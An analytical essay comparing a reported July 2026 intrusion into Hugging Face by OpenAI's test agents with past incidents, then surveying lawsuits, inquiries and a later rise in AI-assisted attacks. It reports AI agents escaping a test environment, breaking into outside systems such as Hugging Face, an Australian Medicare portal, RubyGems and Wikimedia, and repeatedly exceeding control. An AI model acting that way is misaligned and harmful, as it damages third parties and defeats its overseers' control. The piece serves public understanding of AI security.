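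People broke into GitHub for money, whereas OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face without being told to. Joyce's comparison with the Morris worm depends on this difference.

### An experiment that got out of hand

Two days before Joyce spoke, Schneier had asked how the intrusion differed from the Morris worm, which he called "also an experiment that escaped the lab". The comparison is fair in several respects. Morris didn't want to destroy anything and OpenAI didn't want to attack Hugging Face, but he misjudged how often his program would reinfect a machine, and OpenAI misjudged whether its test environment would contain the software. In both cases the software got in by combining technical flaws with other people's passwords or keys.

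But "escaped the lab" describes OpenAI's models better than Morris's worm. He released the worm on purpose onto a live network.

Cyderes, a security company, cites the Morris worm as a case where the damage didn't match the intent. It says the program was meant to count the machines on the internet, while the appeals court said Morris wanted to demonstrate weak security, but Cyderes' point doesn't depend on which account is right. Morris designed the worm to do almost nothing, and it brought research centres to a halt. The mismatch was reversed in the Hugging Face intrusion, where OpenAI's agents attacked skilfully for days but left nearly everything working.

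Cyderes attributes the small amount of damage to the agents' narrow goal and to competent security work at both Hugging Face and OpenAI. There is good evidence that the goal was narrow, but the praise for OpenAI's security team is too generous, because OpenAI did not recognise the agents as its own until about a week after Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

The analogy does not hold for how the attacks spread. Every computer that the Morris worm infected began attacking others, so the outbreak grew without anyone's help and nobody could recall it. Hundreds of agents took part in the July intrusion, but their models ran on OpenAI's own computers, and there is no report that the models copied themselves onto Hugging Face's. If OpenAI had noticed the attack, it could have ended it by stopping the test.

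The number of victims differs just as much. The worm reached perhaps one in twenty computers on the internet, and other sites lost their email because administrators disconnected them as a precaution. The July intrusion had one main victim, and other companies carried on as usual.

Joyce's comparison is strongest on lasting effects, but the Morris worm's lasting effects are hard to match. Experts met within six days, and within about a month DARPA had set up CERT to fill a gap the worm had exposed. The Hugging Face intrusion does not appear to have led to a new institution of that kind after almost five months.

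### SolarWinds, NotPetya, XZ Utils and Chernobyl

SolarWinds is a better comparison for judging how far the intruder got. Hugging Face and SolarWinds both supply files that thousands of organisations install, and both had intruders who could change their code. The SVR used that access to put a backdoor into genuine SolarWinds updates. At Hugging Face, an agent proposed one draft change to a private repository, and nobody merged it. The July 2026 intrusion therefore resembles the SolarWinds intrusion as it stood in 2019, when the spies were inside the company but had not yet sent its customers anything harmful.

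NotPetya has almost nothing in common with the Hugging Face intrusion except that the victim was a supplier. People can still use it to imagine what a destructive intruder might do from inside Hugging Face, but the mechanism would differ because an altered model, unlike NotPetya, would stay on the machines that downloaded it unless the attacker had also written a worm.

Estimates of the harm averted at Hugging Face in July deserve more scepticism than those for XZ Utils, which is the most tempting comparison because the feared harm didn't happen in either case. Jia Tan had already built the XZ backdoor and was asking Ubuntu to adopt it, so a disaster required only that Andres Freund overlook a half-second delay. The agents at Hugging Face were not trying to reach its users, so a disaster there would have required a different goal as well as worse luck.

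Somebody else could give a similar model a different goal. That is a reasonable cause for worry about future attacks, but it does not make the July intrusion itself more harmful.

"Chernobyl" is common shorthand for an AI accident bad enough to force governments to act. The July events resemble the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 in two ways. The reactor exploded during a test for which operators had disabled safety systems, and OpenAI was running its models with some safeguards deliberately reduced. Outsiders also raised the alarm in both cases. Staff at a Swedish power station detected the radiation before the Soviet Union admitted the accident, and Hugging Face announced its intrusion before OpenAI knew its models were responsible.

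The Chernobyl label greatly overstates the intrusion's harm. At Chernobyl, about 30 people died from the explosion and radiation sickness within months, more than 100,000 had to leave their homes that year, and the land around the plant is still largely closed. Chernobyl also drew a much stronger response. Governments adopted a treaty on early notice of nuclear accidents five months after the explosion, and there appears to be no equivalent for AI.

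Three Mile Island is a closer nuclear parallel. In 1979 a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted, but little radiation escaped and there were no known deaths. By the end of the year American power companies had founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. The accident ruined an expensive reactor, so even this comparison exaggerates the July losses. But the accident does show that an industry can change a great deal after an event that hurt almost nobody outside it.

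### Familiar techniques at a new speed

Some security specialists thought the reaction was overblown from the start. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a SANS Internet Storm Center diary entry for people who defend networks, mainly argues that the techniques were "mundane" and only the autonomy was new. Any experienced defender would recognise an attack that combines exposed credentials with unknown flaws. The diary also stresses that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards, so the test measured the most the models could do, not how a public product behaves. The title of SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, an article summarising a panel discussion of the breach, shows a similar impatience with alarm.

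Much of this still holds. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* agrees that the agents invented nothing. The experts Nextgov interviewed in August mostly rejected the idea that such agents had made existing defences obsolete. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress expected an attack by agents to proceed much like one by a person at a keyboard.

The diary's suspicion that OpenAI's announcement was partly marketing has held up less well. The diary advised treating the story that way until somebody corroborated it. Hugging Face corroborated it within days by publishing its own reconstruction, and METR and Redwood Research later examined the agents' behaviour.

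Another of its reassurances was that the strongest models solved only about 10 to 20 per cent of the tasks in hacking tests such as ExploitGym. This is less comforting than it sounds, because an attacker needs only one way in. If each attempt has a chance *p* of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success (*p*), a person with time for three attempts succeeds 27 per cent of the time. Agents that make 20 attempts succeed 88 per cent of the time without being any more skilled. Their real advantage is smaller because attempts aren't independent, and a well-run company may block all 20 for the same reason. But making many attempts quickly and with little effort can still change the result, even when each technique is old.

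Hugging Face drew a similar conclusion from its own experience, writing that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Agents can test more routes, replace failed ones faster and leave far more evidence for investigators to read, which costs money even if the attack fails.

A faster attack also leaves defenders less time to prevent harm. The agents at Hugging Face went from one dataset worker to administrator-level access in under 13 hours. A human intruder who took two weeks over the same steps would have given the company ten working days to notice. The diary concedes most of this when it describes AI as "compressing the economics of attacks". It differs from Joyce mainly on whether a large change in cost and speed should be called historic, and less on what happened.

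Companies usually test a security update before installing it everywhere, because a faulty one can crash their computers. Joyce thinks attackers may now exploit a newly announced flaw before the testing ends, so companies should "blindly accept patches" for devices connected directly to the internet. He would rather risk an outage like CrowdStrike's than a ransomware attack.

This conflicts with the advice from PyPI and the FBI to wait several days before installing new releases. Installing at once can bring in malicious code as well as cause an outage. NotPetya and SolarWinds both reached their victims through a supplier's real update system, and a company that installed updates without checking them would have installed the malicious ones as soon as they appeared.

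The two recommendations are mostly compatible because they apply to different software. Joyce was talking about manufacturers' fixes for exposed equipment, where attackers can easily exploit a known flaw. Delays suit the hundreds of components in a build pipeline, because few of their new versions fix anything urgent and common update tools already let security fixes skip the delay. The recommendations conflict when an intruder controls the manufacturer's update system and presents malicious code as an urgent fix. Installing at once is probably still right for exposed devices, since attackers exploit known flaws far more often than they take over a manufacturer, but faster attacks don't reduce the risk that a supplier's update is malicious.

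### Why nobody has charged OpenAI

Schneier also asked in August why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law used to convict Morris. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* had already argued that OpenAI's own announcement seemed to contain every element of the offence. No criminal charge appears to have followed by early December 2026.

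Intent is the obstacle, because prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, as Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Morris could not easily deny knowing them, because he built his worm to enter computers where he had no account, whereas nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson he would not be considering a charge under the Act as it stands.

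Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued the opposite at a Senate hearing. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the July events would make them read like an indictment containing a confession. The comparison shows how strange the result is, but it depends on treating an agent like an employee, which is the point in dispute. A court can examine an employee's knowledge and intentions and sometimes attribute them to the company, but no court has decided whether anything in an AI agent counts as either.

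The lawyer Elimu Kajunju has a more promising argument. He told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an accident can say it didn't know its models could do this. OpenAI's agents had reached other systems before July, which might count against the company. That would depend on what its staff had noticed by 9 July, since OpenAI may have found some of the earlier cases only when it looked for them afterwards.

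The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) pointed to a clause that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". The clause requires intentional access, and recklessness applies only to the damage. Giving a powerful model a hacking test with its safeguards reduced may well have been reckless, but that alone would not meet the requirement. The firm also cites a 2021 case in which a court let a similar claim proceed over a remote Porsche update that had unintended effects on a car. The case only slightly supports applying the clause here, because Porsche had chosen to send the update to the car.

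Five months without charges is weak evidence that there will be none. Prosecutors did not indict Morris until July 1989, almost nine months after the worm.

Civil cases have moved faster. On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. It also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the case meritless.

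That law removes OpenAI's most obvious defence, but the nonprofit may still lose. The computer crime law requires that somebody "knowingly" accessed the system or caused the access, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The new law also concerns harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents broke into Hugging Face, not the nonprofit. Hugging Face does not appear to have sued.

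On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing, so his case does not depend on proving that the company committed a hacking crime. His office does allege, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that OpenAI was "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state wants fines of $2,500 per violation, the surrender of profits and a court order to stop the harm.

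The size of the fines depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If each of those incidents were one violation, the fines would total just over $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. They would reach $2.5 billion if the court instead counted each misled user and there were a million of them.

Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer. This partly supports OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab faces, but doesn't show that OpenAI took enough care.

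### What else has changed since July

State and federal officials began questioning OpenAI. Alabama and other states wrote to the company in early August. The Iowa Attorney General's Office said the group considered OpenAI's failure to ensure its products' safety an imminent risk to their states. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and called the company's decisions "reckless". Delaware has unusual influence because it had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that the state's justice department has also served a subpoena.

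These inquiries are consequences of the July intrusion in a fairly strict sense, since it is their stated reason. So far they have mostly produced information rather than rules, and sometimes little of it. California complains that OpenAI answered the state's subpoena mostly with public material and redacted documents.

The public has nevertheless learned a good deal about earlier accidents. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Bonta's suit lists intrusions at the software registry RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others. It also alleges that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations, and that some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. If agents did reach such records, these lesser-known cases may have harmed individuals' privacy more than the Hugging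 Face intrusion did.

An agent can break the rules of a test without leaving the company's systems, and one published case may cover several episodes, so the difference between the total of 19 and the 80 losses of control does not mean that OpenAI hid the other 61. The published cases also aren't evidence that such accidents became more common after July, because most of them came earlier.

One of the June cases had the largest political effect outside the United States. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear about it until September, Information Age reported. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tougher treatment of AI companies. The Hugging Face intrusion did not cause this breach, which happened a month earlier, but it may be a large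 part of why the breach was disclosed, because OpenAI had much more reason to search its records after July. OpenAI has not publicly tied the discovery to the Hugging Face investigation.

Testing practice has changed most clearly at OpenAI, which cut off outside network access for its research jobs. Other organisations also seem to have had plenty to fix. AISI's agents had taken unauthorised actions in some of its own tests, and in most of the summer's cases at other companies the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Duncan Greatwood of Xage Security told Nextgov that telling an agent what not to do is not enough, and that separate controls should make forbidden systems unreachable. This is sound advice, but there is no public count of the laboratories that now follow it.

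Legislation and insurance have changed less. Congress doesn't appear to have passed any law in response, and the California rule on autonomous AI predates the intrusion by six months. No insurer seems to have published a loss estimate for the July intrusion or attributed new policy wording to it. NotPetya changed insurance because it led to billions of dollars in claims, and the Hugging Face intrusion could not have produced claims on that scale.

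### The autumn rise in AI-assisted attacks

On 24 November Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The timing is the only evidence of a direct link to the July intrusion, and it's poor evidence, though the rise might look like the wave Joyce had predicted. In late September, more than two months after the intrusion, Martin wrote that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record pace of software fixes.

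The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) attributes the change to programs that run a series of AI agents against a target, combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Security testers originally used such programs with permission. The most prominent is Artex, which was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Martin's account of the NCSC's findings does not mention Hugging Face.

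Attackers using these tools did not need anything from the July intrusion. One of the two OpenAI models involved was unreleased, and no one has reported that outsiders obtained it. Hugging Face cancelled the stolen keys, and the flaws the agents exploited were in Hugging Face's own dataset software. No known attack has used one of those keys, and no known attack program copies the agents' methods from the intrusion. Either would be evidence of a direct link.

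Better models are a more plausible cause of both events. Another NCSC article, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (December 2026), attributes the changed risk to the "unrelenting progress" of the leading models. On that view, the July event was an early sign of an ability that criminals soon had in a cheaper form, and the autumn attacks would have happened even if OpenAI's test environment had not failed.

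Publicity could still have played some part. The news may have encouraged criminals to try agents sooner, though nobody has produced evidence of this. It may also have made the rise look steeper than it was, because a company that had read about Hugging Face would be more likely to recognise an AI agent in its logs and mention it in the reports that the NCSC relies on. This change in reporting probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the NCSC describes the new tools as noisy and easy to detect, and a security team would have seen most of that activity whether or not it had heard about Hugging Face.
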